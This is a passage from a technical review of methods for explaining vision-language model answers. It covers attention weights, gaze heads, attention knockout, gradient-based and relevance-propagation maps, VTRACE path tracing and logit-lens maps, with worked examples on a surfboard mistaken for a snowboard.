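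Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, extends the criticism to models that combine several kinds of input. Agarwal argues that attention shows where information goes, but not whether that information determines the answer or how much the image contributed compared with the text. In one illustration, a diagnostic model predicts pneumonia because of a phrase in the clinical notes, while a separate heatmap of the X-ray still highlights the lungs. Agarwal cites Wiegreffe and Pinter alongside Jain and Wallace as evidence against attention, although Wiegreffe and Pinter were defending it. This is a position paper and does not report a new test of attention in VLMs.

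The sink experiments come closer to such a test. Zhang, Martin and colleagues drastically changed the attention maps of four VLMs, and the answers stayed almost the same, much as Jain and Wallace would predict. But the attention they moved was on tokens that had almost no information to pass on. The result is therefore strong evidence against reading raw weights as importance, but weaker evidence against reading the weights that remain after cleaning that way.

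*Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song and colleagues, 2026) studied the question directly in VLMs. According to *AnswerMap*, it found that faithfulness varies from one input to another, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. This can happen when the evidence is redundant. If either end of the surfboard is enough to make the model report a snowboard, hiding one end won't change the answer, even though the model uses both.

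### Heads that follow the object

The case for attention is much stronger for selected heads than for the average of all heads. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads* (2025), the team that described visual sinks found that three heads out of thousands were enough to locate a described object about as well as VLMs fine-tuned for the task. The method selects heads that give the image a lot of attention and concentrate it in a small area, then turns their combined map into a box or an outline. This is evidence that the selected heads locate the object, but it does not show that the model's answer depends on them.

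*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) tests whether a model's output depends on particular attention heads by switching them off. It identifies a group of heads, between 1.7 and 2.6 per cent of the total, that link a description to the matching part of the image. In its examples, a map from these heads alone still highlights the described object, while switching them off largely removes the attention on the object and makes the model draw its bounding box in the wrong place. The output in these tests is a location, so the result may not carry over to yes/no answers.

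Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, instead redirect the attention of selected heads and check whether the description changes. They give Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips of six panels and ask about each panel in turn. A head scores highly if its attention moves to whichever panel the question names:

gaze score = (1 ÷ 6) × Σ_k A(k, k)

A(k, k) is the share of the head's attention that falls on panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head that gives the image little attention scores close to zero, even if that attention follows the panels perfectly. The 100 highest-scoring heads, under 9 per cent of the total, also tracked the panels when the model described the whole strip. Their attention stayed on one panel while the model described it and moved to the next within a few tokens.

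Gandikota and Bau then forced all the image attention of these 100 heads onto one panel and asked the vision-language model what was happening in the strip. A separate language model judged which panel the answer described, and this was the chosen panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, where chance is 16.7 per cent. The rate was 36 per cent when they redirected only 5 heads, and redirecting every head produced gibberish. On COCO photographs, the answer named the object in the chosen box 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25.9 per cent when they redirected other heads.

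The effect differs considerably between models. These are the best results for several of them on the comic strips:

| Model | Gaze heads redirected | Other heads redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Gandikota and Bau conclude that the LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable gaze heads, though LLaVA-1.5-13B scores well above chance. They suggest that gaze heads develop when the vision encoder is trained together with the language model, as in the top three models of the table. The other three kept their encoders frozen. Ovis and Bunny started from the same encoder, which supports this idea, but they also differ in other ways. A map from gaze heads may therefore be a poor choice for the LLaVA-1.5 answer about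 the snowboard.

Even in Qwen3-VL-8B, the experiment shows that forcing these heads' attention onto one place can control the description. It does not show that their ordinary attention explains every answer, and Gandikota and Bau leave open whether the same heads play a part in hallucination. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) adds that the published gaze heads belong to a single step, in which the model reads a panel's content. The published 100 include 23 of the 32 heads that the paper identified with this step, but only 3 of the 18 that it identified with other steps (binding, query and key heads), about as many as expected by chance. A gaze-head map could therefore show which region the model read but miss the heads that led it there.

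Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) report a larger effect in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. Masking the regions that their attention map ranked highest lowered accuracy on V\* by 47.3 percentage points, from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1 points. The 47.3-point drop is more than four times as large as the drops Mann and colleagues measured when they masked the most attended patches, though the two studies used different models and questions.

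But the map of Zhu and colleagues comes from a module they added to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, not from the VLM's own attention. The module extracts visual information for each step of the reasoning, and they trained it with a reward for matching the maps of another vision-language model. The result shows that training can produce attention that marks important regions. Part of the drop may also reflect good localization, because V\* questions are about particular objects, and hiding the object makes the question hard to answer whatever region the model would otherwise have used.

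### Attention knockout

Attention knockout measures the effect of chosen attention links by blocking them. To stop position t from drawing on position s, a researcher sets the score q_t · k_s ÷ √d to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. The measure is the relative change in the probability of the original answer:

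change = (p_blocked − p_original) ÷ p_original × 100%

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the change is −60 per cent.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used knockout to trace how image information reaches the answer in four LLaVA models. They selected about 5,500 questions of six types, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and analysed only those that each model answered correctly. They blocked one kind of link at a time in a window of nine layers and moved the window through the model. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, they found the following:

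| Blocked link | Where the answer's probability fell | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| From image to question | Layers 0 to 4 | About 60% on average |
| From image to question | Around layer 10 | About 21% in four question types, less in two |
| From question to final position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% |
| From image to final position | Hardly anywhere | Slight in one question type, negligible in the others |

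Image information thus reaches the answer mainly through the words of the question. The usual attention map uses the weights from the final position to the image, the link that mattered least in this experiment. For short answers from LLaVA models, a map of the attention from the question words to the image would follow the main route more closely. Longer descriptions may work differently. Gandikota and Bau made Qwen3-VL-8B switch panels in the middle of a description by redirecting attention only at the generated tokens, and the order of the panels described closely followed their schedule (rank correlation 0.87). Generated words in that model evidently draw on the image directly.

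Zhang, Yadav and colleagues also split the image tokens into those on the objects named in the question and all the others. Blocking the other tokens caused most of the early fall, while blocking the object tokens caused most of the later one. They infer that the model first gathers a general impression of the image and then adds details of the relevant objects. But the early result could have a simpler cause, since the objects often fill only a small part of the picture and blocking everything else removes far more tokens. Blocking an equal number of random tokens would help separate the two explanations.

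A small drop does not prove a link is unimportant either, because the same information may travel through layers outside the window or through other positions. Since all the questions had correct answers, the results may not describe how false answers arise.

The same technique can score a single region. In the surfboard photograph, one could block every text position from attending to the image tokens on the surfboard and check how far the probability of "Yes" falls. This would show whether the answer depends on those tokens, which the attention weights alone cannot show. It could still underestimate the surfboard's influence, because the tokens for the nearby sand and the man's arm also contain information about it. Hiding the surfboard in the photograph removes that information before the encoder can spread it to other tokens.

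## Maps from gradients and from relevance traced through the network

Attention knockout measures one set of links at a time, so scoring each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would take 576 runs. A gradient estimates the effect of all 576 tokens at once. After the model runs forwards, the calculation works backwards through the layers from the answer's logit to find how sensitive the logit is to each number along the way. Unlike raw attention weights, the result depends on which answer's logit is used, so "Yes" and "No" can have different maps.

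### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a logit z with respect to a number x is the slope of z at the current value of x. If the slope is 3, raising x by 0.01 raises z by about 0.03. For large changes, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the logit of "snowboard" depends on s, the strength of the board-shaped evidence in the photograph:

z = 5 × min(s, 1)

If s is 2, a small change in s leaves z at 5, so the gradient is zero. Hiding the surfboard reduces s to 0, which lowers z from 5 to 0. A gradient map would not highlight the surfboard, even though the answer depends on it.

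This flattening is worse for probabilities than for logits. The slope of a token's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Researchers therefore usually take the gradient of the logit. For a yes/no question, they can take the gradient of the difference between the two logits, z_yes − z_no, in one backward pass.

Raw gradients also fluctuate strongly from layer to layer in deep networks, which makes the maps speckled, as Shen (2025) notes in *GLIMPSE*. Most methods therefore combine the gradient with a smoother signal, such as the model's activations or attention weights.

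### Grad-CAM and LLaVA-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM for image classifiers in 2017. It explains a target z from the features in one layer, where A(i, k) is the value of feature k at position i:

1. Run the model and record A(i, k) at every position in the chosen layer.
2. Run backwards from z to get the gradient ∂z/∂A(i, k).
3. Average the gradients over all N positions to get one weight per feature: α_k = (1 ÷ N) × Σ_i ∂z/∂A(i, k).
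4. Score each position: M(i) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A(i, k)).

Suppose a layer has only two features, one for long flat shapes with a weight of 0.5 and one for blue water with a weight of −0.2. A surfboard patch with feature values 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A sea patch with feature values 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which the last step sets to zero.

The averaging in the third step smooths out much of the noise, but it treats a feature as having the same effect everywhere. If the flat-shape feature raises the logit on the surfboard patches and lowers it by the same amount on an equal number of other patches, its weight is zero and the map shows neither effect.

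Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to VLMs as LLaVA-CAM in *From Redundancy to Relevance*, published at NAACL in 2025. LLaVA-CAM can use any layer of the decoder. It takes the features just after the attention step and the rescaling that follows it, where the maps were clearest. To reduce noise in the maps, it averages the maps from several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

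LLaVA-CAM's target is the sum of the logits of all the answer tokens. For a long caption, this has the same weakness as other whole-sentence targets. The method also divides each map by its own highest score, so a layer where the image hardly matters can produce a map as bright as one where it matters a lot.

### Why the result depends on the layer

When asked "Is there any horse?", LLaVA-1.5-7B gave maps that stayed on the horse from the first layers until deep in the network and then became sparse. For school science questions, the maps moved away from the relevant part of the diagram much sooner. To check whether the image tokens still mattered after that point, Zhang, Quan and colleagues removed all 576 of them from a given layer onwards. Accuracy stopped falling when they made the cut at these layers, out of 32:

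| Task | Layer |
|---|---|
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 12 |
| Questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | 18 |
| Yes/no questions about objects (POPE) | 22 or 24 (the paper gives both) |
| Captions | About 30 |

They suggest that harder questions need more layers of reasoning after the model has read the image. The pattern also fits the knockout experiments, in which image information moved into the words of the question in the early and middle layers. After that, the image tokens have little influence left for a map to show. For a POPE question about a snowboard, even a bright LLaVA-CAM map from layer 28 would be hard to interpret. They tested only models of about 7 billion parameters, so the layer numbers may not apply to larger ones.

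Very early layers are also a poor choice, because the gradient passes back through more of the network and picks up noise. *What's in the Image?* (2024) reports that attention in LLaVA-1.5 locates image details well only in the middle layers, roughly 16 to 24. That result concerns attention, but it makes those layers a reasonable place to start. Comparing maps from several layers is safer than relying on one.

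Zhang, Quan and colleagues also report that many features contribute to the map in layer 32, the last layer. They speculate that the model looks back at the image there before answering. The decoder's structure makes this doubtful, because after the attention step in the last layer, positions no longer exchange information, and the answer's logits come only from the positions that predict the answer. Nothing that LLaVA-CAM measures at an image position in that layer can affect the answer, so the gradients at those positions must be zero. A bright map could still appear if the calculation averaged gradients over all positions, including those of the answer, and applied the resulting weights to the image features.

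*ShortV* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 by freezing its image tokens, leaving their vectors unchanged in a given layer. Freezing had the least effect in the first layers and in the deep ones, including the last. In the last layer it could not have had any effect, for the reason just given. Image information might still reach the answer position through attention in layer 32, but testing that would require blocking that attention.

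### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a method in 2021 that combines gradients with attention weights. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the target with respect to that weight and keeps only positive products. It then averages over the heads of each layer:

Ā_ℓ = average over heads of max(0, A_ℓ × ∂z/∂A_ℓ)

Each pair of positions has its own attention weight and gradient, which are multiplied together. The gradient estimates how much the logit would rise if one position attended slightly more to the other. It depends on the value vector of the attended position, so an attention sink with a tiny value vector usually gets a tiny gradient. In the earlier example, the sink has an attention weight of 0.5 and the surfboard patch has a weight of 0.05. If their gradients are 0.02 and 3, the products are 0.01 and 0.15, so the surfboard patch is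 now fifteen times as bright as the sink.

To include indirect routes, the method starts with a table R in which each token is relevant only to itself, and updates it layer by layer:

R ← R + Ā_ℓ × R

The map is the answer position's row of R. As in attention rollout, a patch can gain relevance through another patch that took information from it. The calculation is still a heuristic, because the gradient in an early layer already reflects how strongly later layers pass the information on, and multiplying by those layers' tables counts this again.

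Dropping the negative products also removes evidence against the target. If the sea makes "snowboard" less likely, the sea stays dark in the map for "snowboard". A separate map for "No" or "surfboard" can reveal this evidence.

Noise becomes a serious problem in deep models. Shen applied the method to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which has 64 layers. Maps from all the layers correlated negatively with where people looked (−0.15), while maps from only the last 12 correlated positively (0.17). The map therefore depends heavily on which layers are included, though agreement with people does not show that a map is faithful.

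The attention tables also take up a lot of memory. With 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 heads produce 3,000 × 3,000 × 1,152 weights, or about 10.4 billion. At two bytes each, storing them takes about 21 gigabytes, and their gradients take another 21.

### Relevance that adds up to the logit

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the target's logit as a fixed amount of relevance and divides it among the inputs. Working backwards, it gives each number in a layer a share proportional to its contribution to the next layer. For a layer that multiplies inputs x_i by weights w(i, j) and adds them up, the rule is

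R_i = Σ_j [x_i × w(i, j) ÷ Σ_m x_m × w(m, j)] × R_j

If a logit of 4 is the sum of 5 from the surfboard and −1 from the sea, the surfboard receives a relevance of 5 and the sea −1, which still add up to 4. Because the total is conserved, a reader can see how much of the logit comes from each of the image, the question and the earlier words of the answer.

Conservation alone does not make a map faithful, since dividing the logit equally among all the tokens would also conserve it. The total is also partly arbitrary, because adding 10 to every logit in the vocabulary raises it from 4 to 14 without changing any probability. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem. Scores can also become extreme when large contributions nearly cancel. If contributions of 10 and −9.9 add up to 0.1 and the next layer passes back a relevance of 1, their shares of it are 100 and −99.

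Attention is difficult for LRP because it multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input, and because the softmax is not linear. Achtibat and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with AttnLRP. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing the Evidence* that its rules conserve relevance through both the softmax and the multiplication. Shen instead describes it as detaching the softmax and passing relevance only through the values. In that case, a surfboard patch would get credit for the information it supplied, but the word "snowboard" in the question would get none for directing attention to the patch. Yuan and colleagues' description is probably more reliable, because they ran AttnLRP in their experiments and Shen did not include it in his comparisons.

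AttnLRP needs one backward pass for each target token, so explaining every token of a 300-token response separately takes 300 passes. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, it used 87 gigabytes of memory for a sequence of about 3,000 tokens, which would be more than most single graphics processors have.

### GLIMPSE and maps of a whole response

Shen's GLIMPSE builds on Chefer's method and combines the maps of all the tokens in a response. It starts with the same positive products of attention and gradient, which form a table G for each head. It then gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are large:

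head score = ΣG ÷ Σ max(0, gradient)

head weight = softmax(head score ÷ 0.5), taken over the heads of the layer

The head score is an average attention weight, so it lies between 0 and 1 and is often small. A head with a score of 0.05 gets only about 8 per cent more weight than one with a score of 0.01. This may explain why a simple average of the heads worked almost as well in Shen's tests.

The weighting of the layers matters far more. GLIMPSE multiplies the size of each layer's gradients by a factor that grows with depth, exp(0.2 × layer number), and rescales the results to add up to one. This factor halves about every 3.5 layers back from the last, so in a 64-layer model the last 12 layers account for 91 per cent of its total. An earlier layer has much influence only if its gradients are exceptionally large.

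This emphasis on late layers is hard to reconcile with the truncation experiments, in which image tokens stopped mattering well before the end of the network. Differences between the models may explain part of the conflict. For each design choice, Shen also reports only the effect on agreement with human attention. Removing the depth factor made that agreement negative, but this does not establish that the late layers best show what the model used.

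GLIMPSE then accumulates relevance across the layers. The paper defines L_ℓ = I + α_ℓ × E_ℓ, where α_ℓ is the layer's weight and E_ℓ its combined table, and then updates R ← R + L_ℓ × R. Anyone who reimplements this step should check it, because L_ℓ already includes the identity matrix I and the printed formula therefore adds R twice. Rescaling the map removes the overall doubling, but every step between tokens still has half the weight it would have with R ← L_ℓ × R, so indirect routes count for less.

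The last stage weights each generated token t by its probability p_t and by a_t, its average relevance to the words of the question:

β_t = p_t × a_t ÷ Σ_s p_s × a_s

The map of the response is the sum of the token maps, each multiplied by its β. Suppose "rice" has a probability of 0.9 and a question relevance of 0.04, while "noodles" has 0.3 and 0.02. The products are 0.036 and 0.006, so the map for "rice" gets six times the weight of the map for "noodles".

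Shen illustrates this with a photograph of several dishes. The model is asked what is in them and lists rice, a dark sauce or soup, vegetables and noodles, but the photograph shows no noodles. The map for "noodles" highlights a region with nothing that looks like them, and the word contributes little to the map of the whole response because the model gave it a low probability.

This weighting helps summarise what supports a response, but it hides the region behind the hallucination, so the separate map for "noodles" is more useful for studying it. The low weight comes mainly from the model's uncertainty, so a hallucination stated confidently could dominate the combined map. Neither map explains how the highlighted region led to "noodles", if it did.

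In another of Shen's examples, the model answers that a men's restroom is for both sexes, and the map highlights the sinks instead of the urinal. Shen concludes that the model gave the urinal too little weight. But the answer mentions urinals, so the model had evidently recognised them and then drew the wrong conclusion, an error that a map of image regions cannot show.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

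When a VLM generates its reasoning before answering, much of the image's influence may reach the answer through the intermediate words. If the model has already generated "he is carrying a long board with bindings", its final "Yes" may depend more on the word "bindings" than on any image patch directly. A map that traces only direct links from the answer to the image would miss the patches that led the model to generate that word.

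Yuan and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-VL-8B, which they asked to reason step by step before giving a final answer. Only 0.7 per cent of the answer's credit went to the image through direct links. For generated tokens in general, 58 per cent of the direct credit went to the preceding 20 tokens. Their method, VTRACE, also adds up credit from indirect routes. Earlier methods such as FlashTrace follow credit through reasoning words too, but only for a limited number of steps.

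#### Measuring every pair of tokens

VTRACE first builds a matrix W, in which W(i, j) scores how much an earlier token i contributed directly to a later position j. It uses the same ingredients as an attention map, but includes the information behind each weight. In each head h, let f(i, h) be the value vector of token i after the head's output matrix has converted it into the form that the layer adds to the hidden state. The total that attention adds at position j is

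Δ_j = Σ_h Σ_i α_h(j, i) × f(i, h)

where α_h(j, i) is the attention weight from j to i. For image tokens, VTRACE subtracts the average f of all image tokens, and for prompt tokens the average of all prompt tokens. The result, f̃(i, h), is what distinguishes one patch from the others. VTRACE then measures how far this vector points in the same direction as the total:

W(i, j) = (1 ÷ L) × Σ_ℓ max(0, Σ_h α_h(j, i) × f̃(i, h) · Δ_j) ÷ |Δ_j|

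The outer sum runs over all L layers, and |Δ_j| is the length of Δ_j. A patch that contributes a vector of length 0.5 in the same direction as Δ_j scores 0.5 in that layer. It scores zero if its vector is at right angles to Δ_j or points in the opposite direction.

This calculation needs no gradients, but it does not use a target logit, so W describes what a position received regardless of which word the model then chose. For a yes/no answer, W therefore has the same weakness as raw attention.

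#### Adding up all the paths

VTRACE divides W by its largest entry to get Ŵ, then adds up the products along every possible path between two tokens:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Ŵ² contains the paths with one intermediate token, Ŵ³ those with two, and so on. The factor γ can reduce the weight of longer paths, but Yuan and colleagues set it to 1. The series is finite because tokens can contribute only to later ones. Multiplying I + γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + … by I − γŴ cancels every term except I, which gives the formula on the right.

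A sequence of one image patch, one reasoning word and one answer shows how this works. Suppose the entries, after scaling, are 0.1 from patch to answer, 0.5 from patch to word and 0.8 from word to answer:

| Path from patch to answer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 |
| Through the word | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 |

Direct attribution would find only a fifth of the patch's total contribution.

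To give each token a single score, VTRACE uses both what flows out of it and what flows into it:

u = (1 + incoming) × outgoing

Here, outgoing is the token's total contribution to the answer, and incoming is the total it received from earlier tokens. The patch scores (1 + 0) × 0.5 = 0.5. The word scores (1 + 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.2, because its score includes both its own contribution and the part it passed on from the patch. More paths start at early tokens than at late ones, so outgoing scores alone would favour the start of the sequence. Counting both directions removes this bias, so u would be equal for all tokens if every pair had the same entry in Ŵ. But a patch can now score highly because it passed on information from other patches, so the map may still misplace the original evidence.

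Yuan and colleagues illustrate the gain with a photograph of an officer wearing a cap. The relevant patch ranks 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st when they follow only the strongest path, and 2nd when they add up all the paths. Its influence runs through many weak routes, including words such as "wearing" and "badge". Across their measurements, the image's share of the answer's credit rose from 0.7 per cent with direct links to 6.2 per cent with paths of up to eight links and 8.5 per cent with all paths. The cap is a single example, and its rank shows that the method agrees with what a person would consider relevant. VTRACE also did better on deletion and insertion than a version without indirect paths, which is stronger evidence that the extra paths carry influence.

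The balance between direct and indirect paths depends on the scaling. If an unrelated pair of tokens had an entry twice as large as the previous maximum, all three numbers in the example would halve. The direct path would then contribute 0.05 and the indirect one 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The indirect share would drop from 80 to 67 per cent, even though the roles of the patch and the word would be unchanged.

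Averaging W over the layers also discards their order, so the sum can include an impossible route on which a question word receives image information in layer 30 and passes it on in layer 5. W also covers only what attention moves between positions, so it has no entry for the step in which the model chooses a word. A cap can cause the model to write "badge" through the computation at the position before that word, but W records what the position of "badge" draws from the image once the word is there.

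VTRACE also depends on the written reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss important regions when the text does not clearly reflect them. When the question was which ball in a snooker photograph was closest to the player, many of the highest-scoring patches lay on the dark background above the table.

#### Comparing the image with the text

The scores of image and text tokens may still be on different scales. VTRACE therefore masks the image, then the prompt text, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls each time. Call these drops D_image, D_text and D_both. It divides the joint effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each player's contribution over the possible orders of joining:

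φ_image = ½ × (D_image + D_both − D_text)

φ_text = ½ × (D_text + D_both − D_image)

D_image is the effect of masking the image while the text is present, and D_both − D_text is the effect of masking it when the text is already masked. If the drops are 6 for masking the image, 10 for masking the text and 20 for masking both, φ_image is ½ × (6 + 20 − 10) = 8 and φ_text is 12. The image's share is 8 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent.

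VTRACE then multiplies all the image scores by the same number, λ, so that they make up this share of the total. If the share is 0.4, the image scores add up to 1 and the text scores add up to 9, λ is (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (9 ÷ 1) = 6. The order of the patches stays the same, so a map of the image alone doesn't change. The step matters when comparing a patch's contribution with that of a word in the question.

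For a hallucination, the image's share could be informative by itself, since a low share would suggest that the text supported most of the response. But the share describes the whole response, including the correct words, and the earlier words remain in place when VTRACE masks the image. The rescaling also has no effect when one of the contributions is zero or negative. This could happen when the image makes a false claim less likely, a case where readers would particularly want the comparison.

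Once the response exists, VTRACE needs only four forward passes, one to build W and three for the masking. In a typical case, explaining every generated token took 0.26 seconds, only slightly longer than the 0.24 seconds for a single span, because the same matrix is used for all of them. For sequences of about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 gigabytes of memory. Yuan and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

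### Models with several encoders or resolutions

All these methods score positions inside the network, and each position has to correspond to a place in the picture. This is simple in LLaVA-1.5, which has a single 24 by 24 grid. It is harder in Cambrian, which combines features from several vision encoders, and in LLaVA-OneVision, which processes an image at more than one resolution. In LLaVA-OneVision, the same surfboard may appear in both an overview of the photograph and an enlarged crop, and a map has to combine the two sets of scores.

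Xing and colleagues argue that such designs make gradient and transformer-relevance methods hard to apply, because features in different layers no longer line up reliably with regions of the image. For Cambrian, their comparison includes results from Grad-CAM but not from T-MM, which appears to be Chefer's method. Gradients can also stop at the cropping step if ordinary image software performs it outside the network. To trace an answer back to the pixels, Xing and colleagues had to rewrite the cropping as operations that gradients can pass through.

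Even when the model's architecture is suitable, these methods require access to its internal states, and most also require gradients. A researcher who can only send images and questions to a commercial VLM and read its answers cannot use any of them.

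## Maps that decode image positions into words

The logit lens passes a hidden state through the model's output layer, which normally handles only the final position, to find which words the state most resembles. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it for text-only models in 2020. Applied to image tokens, it scores every word in the vocabulary at every patch in one run of the model, without gradients or attention tables.

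### From hidden states to a grid of scores

The output layer has one vector, u_w, for each token w in the vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies it by the hidden state h(i, ℓ) of image token i after layer ℓ:

score(i, w) = u_w · h(i, ℓ)

Suppose hidden states have only three numbers. If a patch's state is (2, 1, 0) and the vector for "surfboard" is (2, 2, −1), the score is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. Repeating this for nine patches might give the following map for "surfboard":

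| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Middle | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The last step is to set the negative scores to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Even where "surfboard" scores high, another word might score higher, such as "beach" with a 9. Some researchers therefore use the rank or probability of "surfboard" at each patch instead of its score.

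Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that in most current VLMs the image tokens come before the question, so their hidden states cannot depend on it. The raw map for "snowboard" is the same whether the question is about snowboards or the weather, and whether the model answers "Yes" or "No". A map for "Yes" would mean little because the patches contain no information about the question, so for yes/no questions a researcher has to map the object's name.

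### Whether a position still describes its patch

These maps assume that the state at a position still describes the patch it came from, although the encoder and decoder mix information between patches. They also assume that the state can be decoded into words from the output vocabulary, although training never requires the model to predict a word at an image position.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested the first assumption by replacing some of the image tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other images. They used COCO photographs with a single small object of the chosen kind. This is how often LLaVA-1.5 stopped identifying an object that it had identified before:

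| Replaced tokens | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6 on average) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| 40 with the highest Integrated Gradients scores | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 40 at random | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The information is evidently concentrated around the object but extends beyond the object's own tokens. The LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they probably come from about 40 images, although 4,318 images passed the selection. LLaVA-Phi, a related model, showed the same pattern, apparently on a larger sample. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that naming and locating an object both rely on the object's tokens in three VLMs.

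Neo and colleagues kept only images in which the model no longer identified the object after they covered it with noise. This excludes objects that the model infers from their surroundings, as it might infer a laptop from a cat. Their result may therefore not hold for hallucinations that come from such inferences.

To test the second assumption, they checked whether the highest-scoring word at each of an object's positions was the object's name. In LLaVA-1.5 it was at 23.7 per cent of positions on average, even when they chose the best layer for each image. That layer was usually well past the middle of the network, averaging 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B the share was only 6.5 per cent. These figures understate how much information the states contain, because many positions decode to something more specific than the object's name. For example, patches on a patterned sweater gave "diam",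 presumably the start of "diamond". Still, a dark area on the map is weak evidence that the model has missed the object.

### Token Activation Map

Raw logit-lens maps often highlight the wrong object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, give the example of a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, where the map for "fork" also highlights the plate. Their method, TAM, estimates the part of the map that earlier words could account for and subtracts it:

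1. Make a raw map A for the target word and a map A_k for every earlier word k in the question and answer, with negative scores set to zero.
2. Give each earlier word a weight r_k, which is the target word's logit-lens score at that word's position. Set the weight to zero if the score is negative or if the earlier word is the same as the target.
3. Combine the earlier maps into a context map: E = Σ_k r_k × A_k ÷ Σ_k r_k.
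4. Choose the number s that makes the squared difference between A and s × E as small as possible, and subtract s × E from A.

Suppose A is 4 on the fork and 3 on the plate, and E is 1 on the fork and 3 on the plate. The best s is (4 × 1 + 3 × 3) ÷ (1² + 3²) = 1.3. After subtraction, the fork scores 2.7 and the plate scores −0.9, which is set to zero.

The overlap probably occurs because related words have similar output vectors, the same problem that made a dog light up in maps for "cat". Li, Wang and colleagues describe it as interference from earlier words, but if the image comes first, the words that follow it cannot have changed the states at its positions. TAM's subtraction is therefore better understood as a contrast between words. It also makes the map for "fork" depend on the words before it, although the raw map does not.

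The subtraction could hide the image region that led to a hallucination. If a model writes "a surfboard and a snowboard", "surfboard" is likely to get a large weight in the context map for "snowboard". TAM may then remove the surfboard from the final map for "snowboard", even if the model mistook the surfboard for a snowboard.

TAM also removes isolated bright spots. It slides a window of three by three tokens over the map and sorts the nine scores in each window. It then averages them with weights that are largest for the middle score:

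weight of rank i = exp(−(i − 5)² ÷ (2c²))

Here c is the standard deviation of the nine scores divided by their mean. With eight scores of 1 and one of 10, c is about 1.41 and the highest score gets only 0.5 per cent of the total weight. The filtered score is then about 1.05, compared with 2 for an ordinary average. The filter could remove an object that covers only one or two tokens in the same way.

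Li, Wang and colleagues evaluated the maps on COCO captions. For object words, they measured the overlap between the bright part of the map and the object's outline, divided by the area the two cover together. For function words such as "the", they measured how much of the map stayed dark. F1-IoU is the harmonic mean of the two. The results for Qwen2-VL-2B were:

| Method | Object overlap | Dark area for function words | F1-IoU |
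|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 21.2% | 51.9% | 30.1% |
| Subtraction only | 22.4% | 69.0% | 33.8% |
| Filter only | 24.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% |
| TAM (both) | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |

Subtraction helps mostly by darkening the maps for function words, which matters little for explaining a content word such as "snowboard". These scores measure how closely the maps match what people expect, and Li, Wang and colleagues do not claim that the scores measure faithfulness.

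### Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, identify two sources of instability in logit-lens maps. A word's map overlaps with the maps of preceding words, and the image is divided into tokens by a fixed grid. A surfboard that spans several tokens may be bright at one and dark at the next, and a slightly different grid could reverse this.

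Their remedy for the grid problem, Evidence Recomposition, computes a map of the same word for copies of the image at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its size. If the model doesn't enlarge the half-size copy, each token covers four times as much of the picture as in the full-size copy, so the boundaries between tokens fall in different places. The method rescales the maps to a common range, aligns them with the original image and averages them, which removes most of the brightness from any spot that is bright in only one map.

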